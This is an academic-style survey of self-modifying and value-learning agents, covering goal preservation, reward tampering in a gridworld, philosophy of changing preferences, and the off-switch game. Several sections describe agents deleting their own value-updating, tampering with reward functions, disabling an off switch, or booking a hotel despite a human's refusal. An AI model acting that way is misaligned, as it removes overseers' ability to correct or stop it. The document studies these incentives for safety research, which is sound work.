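Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program, in the 2000s. It can change any part of its code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to its present utility function. Orseau and Ring later studied agents that choose their next program by its expected value, but didn't specify what such an agent does when several programs are equally good.

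Hibbard (2012) proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent will never change its policy if it requires a strict improvement before doing so. Everitt and colleagues point out that this also applies to the ignorant agent, which sees a tie between rewriting its goal and leaving it alone. Breaking ties in favour of the present policy would protect this agent, but only by luck, since it doesn't understand what the change would do. Theorem 16 holds without such a rule.

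Hibbard noticed that his result might seem to stop an agent from improving its predictions, because a new model of the world can never look better when judged by what the old model expects. His answer is that the agent should instead choose the model that best explains its past observations. His framework already includes this kind of learning, so the agent doesn't need to modify itself to do it. A value learner needs a similar arrangement for its goals.

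### A learner that wants to stop learning

Armstrong observes that an agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn others. One consequence, which Everitt and colleagues list among the problems with realistic agents, is that such an agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn if its designers implement value learning by letting its utility function change as it learns.

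For this point they cite Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*. Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a system that rates possible outcomes and takes whichever action leads to the best one. Its operators supply examples with labels, such as a happy person marked as good, and each example adjusts the ratings. Suppose the system has seen too few examples and gives high ratings to worlds full of cheap robots that imitate happy people. Suppose also that it can predict three things:

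- More examples would lower its ratings of those worlds.
- After that, it would build fewer of the robots.
- It has an action available that would remove its ability to learn from examples.

Such a system might remove its ability to learn. It chooses the action it rates highest, and it currently gives futures with fewer robots a lower rating. Soares adds that the system wouldn't automatically regard its own learning process as good. Its designers value that process because they know the ratings may be wrong, but the ratings don't account for that possibility.

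Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with exploration. Designers often make an agent try random actions now and then so that it doesn't settle too early on a mistaken picture of the world. These actions usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove this behaviour. If designers add a useful behaviour to an agent but not to its utility function, the agent may have a reason to remove it.

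### Deleting the updating

The cake-or-death example can show how large this incentive is. In a variation on Armstrong's version, the odds and options stay the same, but the programmer will announce the correct candidate before the agent acts, whether or not the agent asks. Before the announcement, the agent can delete the part of its program that updates its credences. If it does, it will hear the announcement but still consider both candidates equally likely when it acts, so it will cause three deaths.

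| | After "cake" | After "death" | Present-mixture value | World-conditional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the updating | Bakes one cake | Causes three deaths | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |
| Delete the updating | Causes three deaths | Causes three deaths | 1.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The present-mixture agent would sacrifice up to 0.5 in expected utility to remove its ability to update, while the world-conditional agent would sacrifice as much to keep it.

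In the bottom right cell, the agent has deleted its ability to update, so its later self stays at even odds even after hearing "cake". But when the world-conditional agent looks ahead, it scores that world by its present rule of evidence rather than by its later self's beliefs. Under that rule, the cake candidate has probability 1 wherever the programmer has said "cake", so three deaths in that world are worth 0.

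If an agent scored each option by the credences it would end up with, and could write those credences itself, it would make itself certain of the death candidate and cause three deaths, which it would then value at 3. It would sacrifice up to 1 in expected utility to do this instead of waiting for the announcement.

The updating is less valuable to the world-conditional agent when the programmer is less reliable. But the present-mixture agent's incentive to delete the updating stays at 0.5 as long as the announcement would still change what the agent does.

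If neither agent could edit itself, both would do as the announcement said. A designer who tested them without giving them a way to interfere with their own learning would therefore find no difference between them.

### Learning inside one utility function

Both agents are realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because each predicts its later self correctly and scores the result by its current utility function. The present-mixture agent's utility function assigns 0.5 to a cake and 1.5 to three deaths, whatever the programmer announces. The world-conditional agent's utility function assigns 1 to a cake in a world where the announcement is "cake", 3 to three deaths in a world where it is "death", and 0 to a mismatch. This second function doesn't change when the announcement comes, because it already covers both cases.

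Under Theorem 16, the agent protects whichever utility function it starts with. If that function includes the dependence on evidence, as the bracketed expression in Dewey's formula does, the agent can learn without changing the function and will protect its ability to do so. If learning instead means replacing one function with another, the agent will resist the replacement.

This requires modification independence. Suppose the designers define the correct candidate as whichever one the agent's memory lists as correct when it acts. The agent could then change its score by changing its memory, which would give it the same reason to rewrite itself as the hedonistic agent. The definition has to refer to something outside the agent, such as what the programmer said, rather than the agent's record of it.

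An agent that preserves its learning rule also preserves the rule's faults. A child whose rule is to believe whichever parent it asks first can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask first, and a realistic child will protect that rule too. Theorem 16 only prevents the agent from abandoning the rule it began with, so it doesn't remove the problem of riggable learning.

Preventing the agent with a moving horizon from rewriting itself doesn't remove the conflict with its later self, because it could still work against that self through its other actions. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a Go program that may make a weak move now to limit the options of its later self, which will score positions differently.

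### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt studied replaced goals again, with different colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a computer program calculates the agent's reward. The paper calls this program the implemented reward function, which may differ from the reward function the designers intended.

The paper illustrates the difference with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but at first the implemented function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user in the grid corrects the function if the agent passes over the user's square. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

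| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward from whatever function is in place at each later step | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| Current-reward, foreseeing changes in its own behaviour | Reward by the function in place now | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current-reward, ignoring such changes | Reward by the function in place now | Doesn't avoid the user or change the function itself, and gathers diamonds |
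| Direct learner | Reward by the intended function, which it doesn't yet know | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

The standard agent resembles the hedonistic agent. The two current-reward agents correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents, and the direct learner is a value learner with a single fixed utility function.

Current-reward agents score every later step by the function they have now. If Θₖ stands for the settings of the reward function at the present step k, they replace the usual sum Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with

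Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state of the grid at a later step t, and R is the reward it earns under the given settings. The paper credits this idea to Schmidhuber. It removes the incentive to write an easier reward function, but the agent's behaviour may still be inconsistent. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then take them out again to make room for diamonds.

In the 2016 paper, an agent's ignorance of its own changes was a fault that could lead it to damage itself. In the grid, this ignorance is useful because the agent doesn't foresee that meeting the user will change what it gathers, so it has no reason to stay away. But it also has no reason to seek the user out or to protect the reward function from an accident. The paper leaves the designer to choose between the two current-reward agents, depending on whether it matters more to guard the function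 against accidents or to let the user change it.

Designers may make this choice without realising it. The paper suggests it can depend on the learning algorithm. Some versions of SARSA, a method that learns the value of an action from what the agent does afterwards, may produce agents that foresee their own changes. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will next take the action that is best by its present standards, so it may produce agents that ignore those changes.

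Only the direct learner seeks the correction. It treats what the user provides as evidence about a fixed goal, so it visits the user for the same reason that the world-conditional agent keeps its ability to update. If the grid contained a source it knew to be untrustworthy, it wouldn't change its estimate based on that source's corrections.

These results depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. For the agent that foresees its own changes, the paper assumes that the reward function affects only the agent's own choices, carries no information about how the world will develop, and gives no reward for its own settings. If other agents can inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, arguing that an advanced AI might change its utility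 function to become better at cooperating and bargaining. The realistic agent would still judge such a change by its present goal, and would find that adopting a different goal serves the present one better.

### Agents that fall slightly short of optimal

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent always picks the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that fall slightly short of this. An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice falls short of the best one by at most ε in expected discounted utility. An agent that cannot modify itself and meets this standard in every situation never loses more than ε, but one that can modify itself may meet the standard at the start and still lose far more later.

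The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the first step. An agent that is careless about amounts up to ε may therefore install a policy that will later lose up to

ε / γᵗ⁻¹

or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total, if that is smaller. The first number grows exponentially with t. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the limits are:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
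|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.03 |
| 31 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 1.9 |
| 67 and later | 10, which is everything |

Heavier discounting makes the limit rise faster. If γ is 0.5, the agent may lose everything by the ninth step.

This affects value learners. Suppose the world-conditional agent in the deletion example has to wait for the programmer's announcement. Keeping its ability to update is worth 0.5 if the announcement comes at once, but with γ = 0.9, it is worth less than 0.01 if the announcement is 38 or more steps away. An agent that ignores differences in expected utility of up to 0.01 might then delete this ability, even though doing so lowers its expected utility.

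Tětek and colleagues found that mistakes in what the agent knows don't compound in this way. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, and it otherwise chooses perfectly, it may lose up to 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. With a similar error in its beliefs about the world, it may lose up to about 1.65. Neither limit grows from step to step, because the agent rejects any new policy that looks worse by its own slightly mistaken standard.

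These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't show that a typical agent comes near them. The model also leaves out people who might notice the decline and correct it. How much the losses matter depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care so little about the distant future, they have lost only ε by their own standard. But designers often use discounting because it makes planning easier, in which case the later losses are real.

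### Whether trained systems protect their goals

Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices these models make fit one. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit was better for larger models, which also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

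Mazeika and colleagues then measured how models rate changes to their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes where a model preferred one to the other, and described a future in which that preference had been reversed. They defined the severity of a reversal as the gap in utility between the two outcomes. A realistic agent should dislike severe reversals most, because its later self would give up more each time it had to choose. Their corrigibility score is the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility that the model gave it, so a lower score means that the model objects more to severe reversals. The score fell as model size increased.

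This is what we would expect from Omohundro's argument, but it is weak evidence that the models would act to protect their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values. The models rated descriptions of changes, and their answers did not affect whether a change took place.

They also found that the larger models discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to, and not by a constant factor as the theorems assume. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can disagree with its later self's choices even if its goals never change. Suppose it divides the value of anything n months away by n + 1. It prefers a payment of 12 in eleven months to one of 10 in ten months, because 12/12 is more than 10/11. Ten months later, it can have 10 now or 12 in a month, and it takes the 10 because 12/2 is 6. A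 realistic agent that foresaw this would have a reason to modify itself, which Theorem 16 doesn't allow for.

Later papers have questioned whether preferences found by this kind of test reveal motives. *Mind the Gap* (2026) counts such results as stated preferences, which often differ from behaviour in both people and language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenters first showed that models changed the quality of their work in realistic tasks when urged to or given other explicit cues. They then offered the models outcomes with high fitted utility as a reward for good work. The paper concludes that coherent preferences in forced choices aren't evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere.

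The format of the test may also account for part of the result. A language model that must answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word) scores each option and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a standard economic model of choice uses the same formula, with utilities as the scores. Anyone can therefore read utilities from a single choice of this kind, whether or not the system has anything like a goal. Researchers still need to test whether the same utilities explain other choices. The close fit that Mazeika and colleagues found across many pairs is some evidence that they do, but only within the same kind of test.

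Even if the fitted utilities are real, the theorems may not apply. Theorem 16 concerns an agent that always picks the best option and knows what each change to itself would do. A model that picks its highest-rated outcome a little over 60% of the time is far from that, and with errors this large, the limits that Tětek and colleagues derived would rule out very little. In practice, developers also change a model's preferences from outside, by training it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* did this deliberately, training an open-source model to have a chosen attitude to risk and then recovering that attitude from its answers to questions it hadn't seen in training.

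The reversal test also doesn't distinguish learning from replacement, because it describes a future in which the model prefers the other outcome without specifying why its preference changed. A world-conditional learner would accept the reversal if it came from good evidence about the correct goal, but not if someone had overwritten the goal. A low corrigibility score could come from a model that rejects both kinds of change, or from one that assumed there was no good reason for the change.

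## Discovering a value and merely changing it

An agent that expects to have different preferences tomorrow must decide whether to plan by them or guard against them. The right choice seems to depend on what causes the change. Later preferences look like an improvement if they come from better evidence about the goal, but not if they come from a drug or a hacker. Philosophers have worked out this distinction most fully for beliefs, where it is easier to say what counts as an improvement.

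### Deferring to a later belief

Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*. It requires that

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

Here P₁(A) is a person's credence in a claim A today, and P₂(A) is her credence in it later. Skyrms's version of Good's theorem requires her to be 90% sure of A now, on the supposition that she will be 90% sure of it next week. Her credence today should therefore equal her expected later credence. Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics applies the same requirement to credences about goals. Under the reflection principle, as Briggs writes in *Distorted Reflection*, we should treat our future selves as experts.

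People shouldn't always treat their future selves as experts. The blog post *Desire Reflection* gives the example of someone who knows that a blow to the head will make her believe tomorrow that the Earth is flat. She shouldn't believe it today. The same goes for someone who expects to take a drug that will convince her she can fly. But someone who expects surprising new information to persuade her rationally that the Earth is flat should already think it probably is, because she knows that strong evidence for it exists.

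Forgetting is another exception. A woman who is certain what she ate for breakfast shouldn't become less certain because she expects to have forgotten it in a year. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking companion principle for forgetting. Some cases are harder to classify. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory between the wakings. On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2, but some philosophers argue that when she wakes on Monday she should give it 1/3. She can foresee this change, so it looks like a counterexample to reflection. Monton (2002) defends the principle by building on van Fraassen's treatment of forgetting.

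Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples against the reflection principle mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresees a period when his mind won't work properly. These exceptions limit the principle's usefulness, because a person can apply it only if she can already tell learning from malfunction.

### The same rule for desires

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, states a counterpart for desires:

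Des₁(X) = E₁[ Des₂(X) ]

Des₁(X) is how desirable a person finds X today, all things considered, and the right side is how desirable she expects to find it later. He calls this rule Desire Reflection. It allows foreseen changes of taste, so someone may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She breaks the rule only if she wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

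A person who breaks the rule can lose money. Suppose a stand will give her orange juice in two days unless she changes the order. Today she pays 10 cents to switch to coffee, and tomorrow she pays 10 cents to switch back. She ends up with the juice and is 20 cents poorer. Arntzenius grants that she could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds such preferences worrying.

His argument needs only a weaker rule, Weak Desire Reflection, under which evidence alone should never produce a foreseeable shift in desire. He supports it by imagining a friend who started with the same beliefs and utilities as you and has since learned more. If the friend can't share what he learned but can tell you what to do, you should surely do it. A future self who differs from you only in having more information is in the same position as the friend.

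We can test both rules on a student, Ines, who must choose between working at a law firm and teaching. She rates law at 8 and teaching at 6, but she is certain that a summer at the firm would show her she dislikes the work, and that she would then rate law at 2. Under Weak Desire Reflection, she should rate law at 2 now and take the teaching job. If she instead thought the summer was equally likely to leave her rating law at 2 or 10, she should rate it at 6 today.

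Suppose Ines has learned that she dislikes law and rates it at 2, and someone offers her a pill that will make her like it. After taking it, she will rate law at 9 and teaching at 3. If she were certain to take the pill, the full rule would require her to want the law job already, which is no more sensible than believing today that the Earth is flat because a blow to the head will make her believe it tomorrow. The weak rule doesn't require this, because the pill gives her no evidence. Her future self also differs from the better-informed friend, because it doesn't share her present utilities.

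This doesn't prove that she should refuse the pill. If she dislikes law only because it bores her, she may already prefer a law career she enjoys to a teaching career, in which case the pill may be a good choice by her present utility function. If she dislikes law because she thinks the firm's work harms people, the pill would only stop her from minding the harm. The rest of this example assumes the second reason, and her present utility function rates a law career at 2 even with the pill.

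*Desire Reflection* argues that people sometimes shouldn't defer to their later desires, even well-informed ones. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000, and because of an administrative error she has a 0.01% chance of winning without one. Later she learns whether she won but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whatever the result, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would then be a dollar better off. She can foresee this hope but should still buy the ticket, because her later self takes the result as given and ignores how much buying a ticket improves her chance of winning.

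The post therefore rejects Arntzenius's averaged form and keeps a conditional one modelled on van Fraassen's principle. Conditional on later valuing not buying at $1,000, Mary should value it at $1,000 now. She does, because she will later value it at that amount only if she has won.

### Three ways to plan for a change of taste

Economists have asked what people should do when they expect to want something different later, whatever the reason. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who plans his spending over time and can revise the plan later. If he weights each date by how far away it is, he will generally abandon his first plan even if nothing unexpected happens, unless he discounts at a constant rate. If he doesn't notice the problem, he becomes a spendthrift. If he does, he can bind himself in advance or choose the best plan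 that he will actually follow.

Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) considers someone whose own choice changes her tastes. She is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. She would most like to try it and then stop, but trying it will make her want to carry on. These numbers are added to his example:

| What happens | Value by her standard today | Value by her standard after trying the drug |
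|---|---|---|
| She abstains | 6 | 3 |
| She tries it and stops | 10 | 4 |
| She tries it and carries on | 0 | 8 |

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best today without considering that she may abandon it. She tries the drug, intending to stop, but keeps taking it, so she ends up with an outcome worth 0 by today's standard.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what her later self will do and treats it as fixed. She knows that if she tries the drug she will carry on, so she compares 0 for trying it with 6 for abstaining, and abstains. If a clinic could make her stop, she would accept a loss of up to 4 in utility to use it.

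A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best today and keeps to it. She tries the drug and stops, which is worth 10 today. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), arguing that the ability to keep a resolution can benefit a person at every stage. In this example, the resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated chooser by both standards, 10 to 6 and 4 to 3. But once she has tried the drug, abstaining is no longer possible. She must choose between 4 and 8, and it isn't obvious why she should take the 4 because of a plan she made under her old tastes.

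In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz supports the sophisticated view. He argues that only the agent's preferences at the time of a choice matter to that choice, and that she should treat her future self as she would treat another person.

The present-mixture agent in Armstrong's example is a sophisticated chooser, because it correctly predicts that it will obey the programmer's answer. Its willingness to delete its own updating corresponds to paying the clinic. The other two methods would lead it to different mistakes:

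| Method, with present-mixture scoring | What the agent expects if it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | It will cause three deaths whatever it hears, worth 1.5 | It doesn't care whether it asks, but obeys the answer if it does |
| Sophisticated | It will obey the answer, worth 1 | It refuses to ask and causes three deaths |
| Resolute | It will keep to its plan of causing three deaths, worth 1.5 | It doesn't care whether it asks, and ignores the answer |

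The agent resembles Hammond's drug user except in the reason for resisting the change. Her later craving is not evidence of how good it is to keep taking the drug, so she has no reason to revise the values she assigns today. But the agent's values of 0.5 for a cake and 1.5 for three deaths are only estimates, and the programmer's answer would improve them. If the agent uses world-conditional scoring, the three methods agree, because the best plan today is to ask and obey, and the later self will want to obey.

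But naive and sophisticated plans can also coincide when a consumer's tastes simply change. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls this case effectively consistent because the consumer never revises the plan. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't show that a later preference is well informed.

### When neither self is the expert

The pill leaves Ines with two standards, and *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper on well-being, describes how each gives strange results if always applied. If we judge every change of desire by the desires we had before it, nearly any change looks like a mistake, because we work less hard for things we no longer want. By that standard, we should have kept the desires we had as children. If we judge by the desires we will have afterwards, we should prefer desires that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting to take up woodworking rather than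 travel to Mars. The easiest course would be to enter a machine that makes us want whatever happens anyway. The agents in Armstrong's two cake-or-death problems go wrong in the same two ways.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* adds cases in which the later self's preferences can't settle the matter because they depend on the choice. In one, a person will prefer whichever life she chooses, and in another, she will always prefer the life she didn't choose.

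L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers choices that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her best-known realistic example is becoming a parent, and her fanciful one is becoming a vampire. She argues that before such a choice, we can't assign a value to the new life by imagining what it would be like, so we can't choose in the way we usually think a rational person should. Pettigrew objects that we can still apply expected utility theory by using what other parents report to spread our credence over the utilities we might turn out to have. This treats parenthood much as Houlding treats the banana. Paul replies that such evidence describes other people, and that someone who chooses her life by it has set aside her own point of view. Even perfect evidence would leave a further question, because a parent both discovers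 what parenthood is like, which resembles Ines's summer at the firm, and acquires new preferences, which resembles taking the pill.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew doesn't try to identify the one self whose preferences count. He gives weights to a person's past, present and future selves and takes the weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Ines gives her present self a weight of w and her later self the rest. Teaching without the pill is worth 6 to both. Law with the pill is worth 2 to her now and 9 to her later self, so its average is

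2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

This exceeds 6 if w is less than 3/7, or about 43%. If her present self and ten later selves, one for each of the next ten years, had equal weight, law with the pill would average about 8.4.

A weighted average can favour the pill simply because the pill creates many selves that are easy to please. Pettigrew doesn't require equal weights, so Ines could give little weight to selves that have lost most of what she now cares about. But she might then also ignore a self who had changed just as much through honest experience. She could treat the two differently only if she already knew which change was a discovery. The average also requires a common scale for different selves, and Arntzenius notes that it may make no sense to compare the strength of desires at different times.

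### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues model this problem as an AI acting on a person whose reward function (the numbers she assigns to what happens) can change at each step, partly because of what the AI does. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function she might come to have. The designers then have to choose which of these reward functions the AI should use.

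Bob's case is normatively ambiguous, because he dislikes conspiracy content until the AI exposes him to it and then wants more. For three steps with him, the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare give these results:

| The AI scores each step by | What it does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's preferences at that step | Shows him conspiracies | Rewards it for making people easier to satisfy |
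| His preferences at the end | Shows him conspiracies | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| His initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Can lock in early preferences |
| The preferences he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on them |
| His preferences at that step, but only under policies that don't alter how they evolve | Leaves him alone | May leave little for the AI to do |
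| His present preferences, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Less capable, and still allows some influence |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Requires a moral judgement |
| Every set he could have, acting only if none rates the result below inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Scoring by initial preferences can still reward an AI for changing a person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still scores by his initial preferences.

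Looking only one step ahead isn't a reliable fix either. A recommender system that does this may show users clickbait because the immediate reward is higher, even though users later lose trust in its recommendations. With a longer horizon, the system would take that loss of trust into account, but it would also have time to influence users in slower ways.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the numbers can change our verdict. Suppose Bob's numbers described exercise classes instead of conspiracies, so that he dreads the first class and then loves the rest. Taking him to a class might seem like a good idea, even though the model is identical. Any rule that uses only these numbers gives the same verdict in both cases, so whatever makes one change an improvement must come from outside them.

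### The premise behind world-conditional scoring

World-conditional scoring avoids the choice between present and future preferences, but it assumes that something makes a candidate utility function correct. If nothing does, the 0.5 in Armstrong's example can't be a credence. The agent may then be like the council that cares equally about parks and libraries, a case where present-mixture scoring is right.

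The formula can work without a fact about value if a fixed rule takes its place, such as "the correct candidate is the one the programmer names". The agent can then be uncertain which candidate the rule will select and use evidence to predict it. It also plans consistently, as Dewey's agent does.

A consistent rule isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose Ines's rule is that her correct utility function is whichever one she has after settling into a job. The pill then makes law correct in the worlds where she takes it, and law scores 9 against 6 for teaching. Now suppose her rule is to use the utility function she would have after trying both jobs without drugs. She has already learned that she dislikes law, so law scores 2 and she refuses the pill. Both rules are fixed and allow world-conditional scoring, but only the first lets her change which goal is correct by taking the pill. Conservation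 of expected ethics would exclude that rule if she can avoid taking the pill.

A realist about value, who thinks that some things are good regardless of what anyone wants, can explain why the second rule is better. Trying a job gives Ines evidence about whether it is worth doing, but taking the pill doesn't. *The Desire Machine* defends a partial version of this view, in which desires can fit their objects well or badly, as beliefs can be true or false. The standard of fit may differ between individuals. For example, it is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner to want it.

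Realists still have to explain how desires should respond to beliefs about what is good. One simple answer is that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she expects it to be good. Many philosophers believe David Lewis showed that this thesis is incompatible with Bayesian decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that his argument relied on a condition inconsistent with the version of the theory he used. But the paper also refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

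Anti-realists deny that any such independent standard exists. They can still define the correct utility function as the one a person would reach by a process she now accepts, such as gathering facts and making her desires more coherent. Ines could then reject the pill because it isn't part of that process. *The Desire Machine* objects that coherence is too weak a test. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of those she had at five, yet the change was appropriate, and a cruel person can have perfectly coherent desires. It also notes that observation supplies new data for beliefs, but that desires have no obvious equivalent. An anti-realist could answer that the process may include trying things and noticing how one reacts, but she would then have to say which reactions count, since the pill would produce reactions too.

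Other anti-realists may accept that there is sometimes no correct way to combine two goals. In Isaac Levi's approach, which London and Mohseni contrast with their own, the agent considers every possible weighting of its values and rules out only options that are not best under any of them. In cake-or-death, cake is better if its weight is above 0.75 and the deaths are better if it is below, so both options would remain permissible until the agent applied some further value.

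The designers of a value learner must write down a rule for learning values whether or not realism about value is true. A realist will worry that the rule fails to track what is actually good, and an anti-realist will worry that it departs from what people would accept on reflection. Either way, the agent will treat whatever the rule outputs as correct by definition, so it can't discover from its own evidence that the rule is wrong.

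## Accepting correction because one is uncertain

If an agent's learning rule is wrong, someone else may have to correct the rule or switch the agent off. One proposal is that the agent will accept this if it is uncertain about its goal. If it is trying to give a person what she wants, and she knows more about that than it does, her decision to switch it off is evidence that its plan was bad.

### The off-switch game

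Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this idea into a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot wants to maximise her utility and has three options:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead. This is worth E[U].
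- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human lets it go ahead if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either, so a robot that faces a rational human never loses by waiting. It gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues compare this to the value of information, as in Good's theorem, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

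Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, because the human stops the robot whenever the action would harm her.

This result depends on world-conditional scoring. A robot that used present-mixture scoring would value the action at today's average of 0.2, even in worlds where the human had just approved it. She approves it 60% of the time, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, less than the 0.2 from acting immediately, and the robot would disable its switch. It would treat her decision as a random event with a 40% chance of shutting it down, not as evidence about the action's value. As *The Off-Switch Game* points out, the average is a safe substitute only if the agent can't learn any more about its utility function, and here the robot could learn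 more from the human's decision.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

This is more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. When good and bad actions have equal stakes, as here, a robot that favours acting will wait only for someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

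Sometimes we don't want a machine to let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch, because it is confident about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether to stop it.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the paper also considers a human whose chance of approving the action rises smoothly with U. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

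σ² × r − |μ| × P(C)

Here r is the average rate at which her chance of approving increases with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is very uncertain and she judges well, and less when it already strongly favours one option.

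Designers could strengthen this incentive by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but the robot would then be less useful to the human. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Later papers relaxed the assumptions about beliefs and mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis represents an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and that its robot never learns her preferences. In their version, the robot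 uses a machine-learning model to estimate her utility function from the preferences she reveals between options. They prove that when her rationality is limited, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utility function rather than relying on a single best estimate.

Benavoli and colleagues also point out that companies training language models ask people which of two answers is better without letting them reply that the answers can't be compared. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A machine that learns from her choices then treats the inconsistency as error and underestimates how rational she is, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

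### Hearing an answer and obeying it

Even a small chance of human error can stop a confident robot from deferring. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses a robot, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once.

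Now let ε be the probability that her answer is misleading. She might mishear the question, lie, or be mistaken about what she wants. Asking and doing as she says is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2%, this is less than 40, and Rob books the hotel without asking.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies to an agent that can still choose any of its options after it learns something. In the off-switch game, the robot can't go ahead once the human has said no. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice if it can then decide for itself. But if she says no, booking is still worth about 2.8 by Rob's revised beliefs, so Rob books anyway. Good's theorem therefore gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, but not to give her the final decision.

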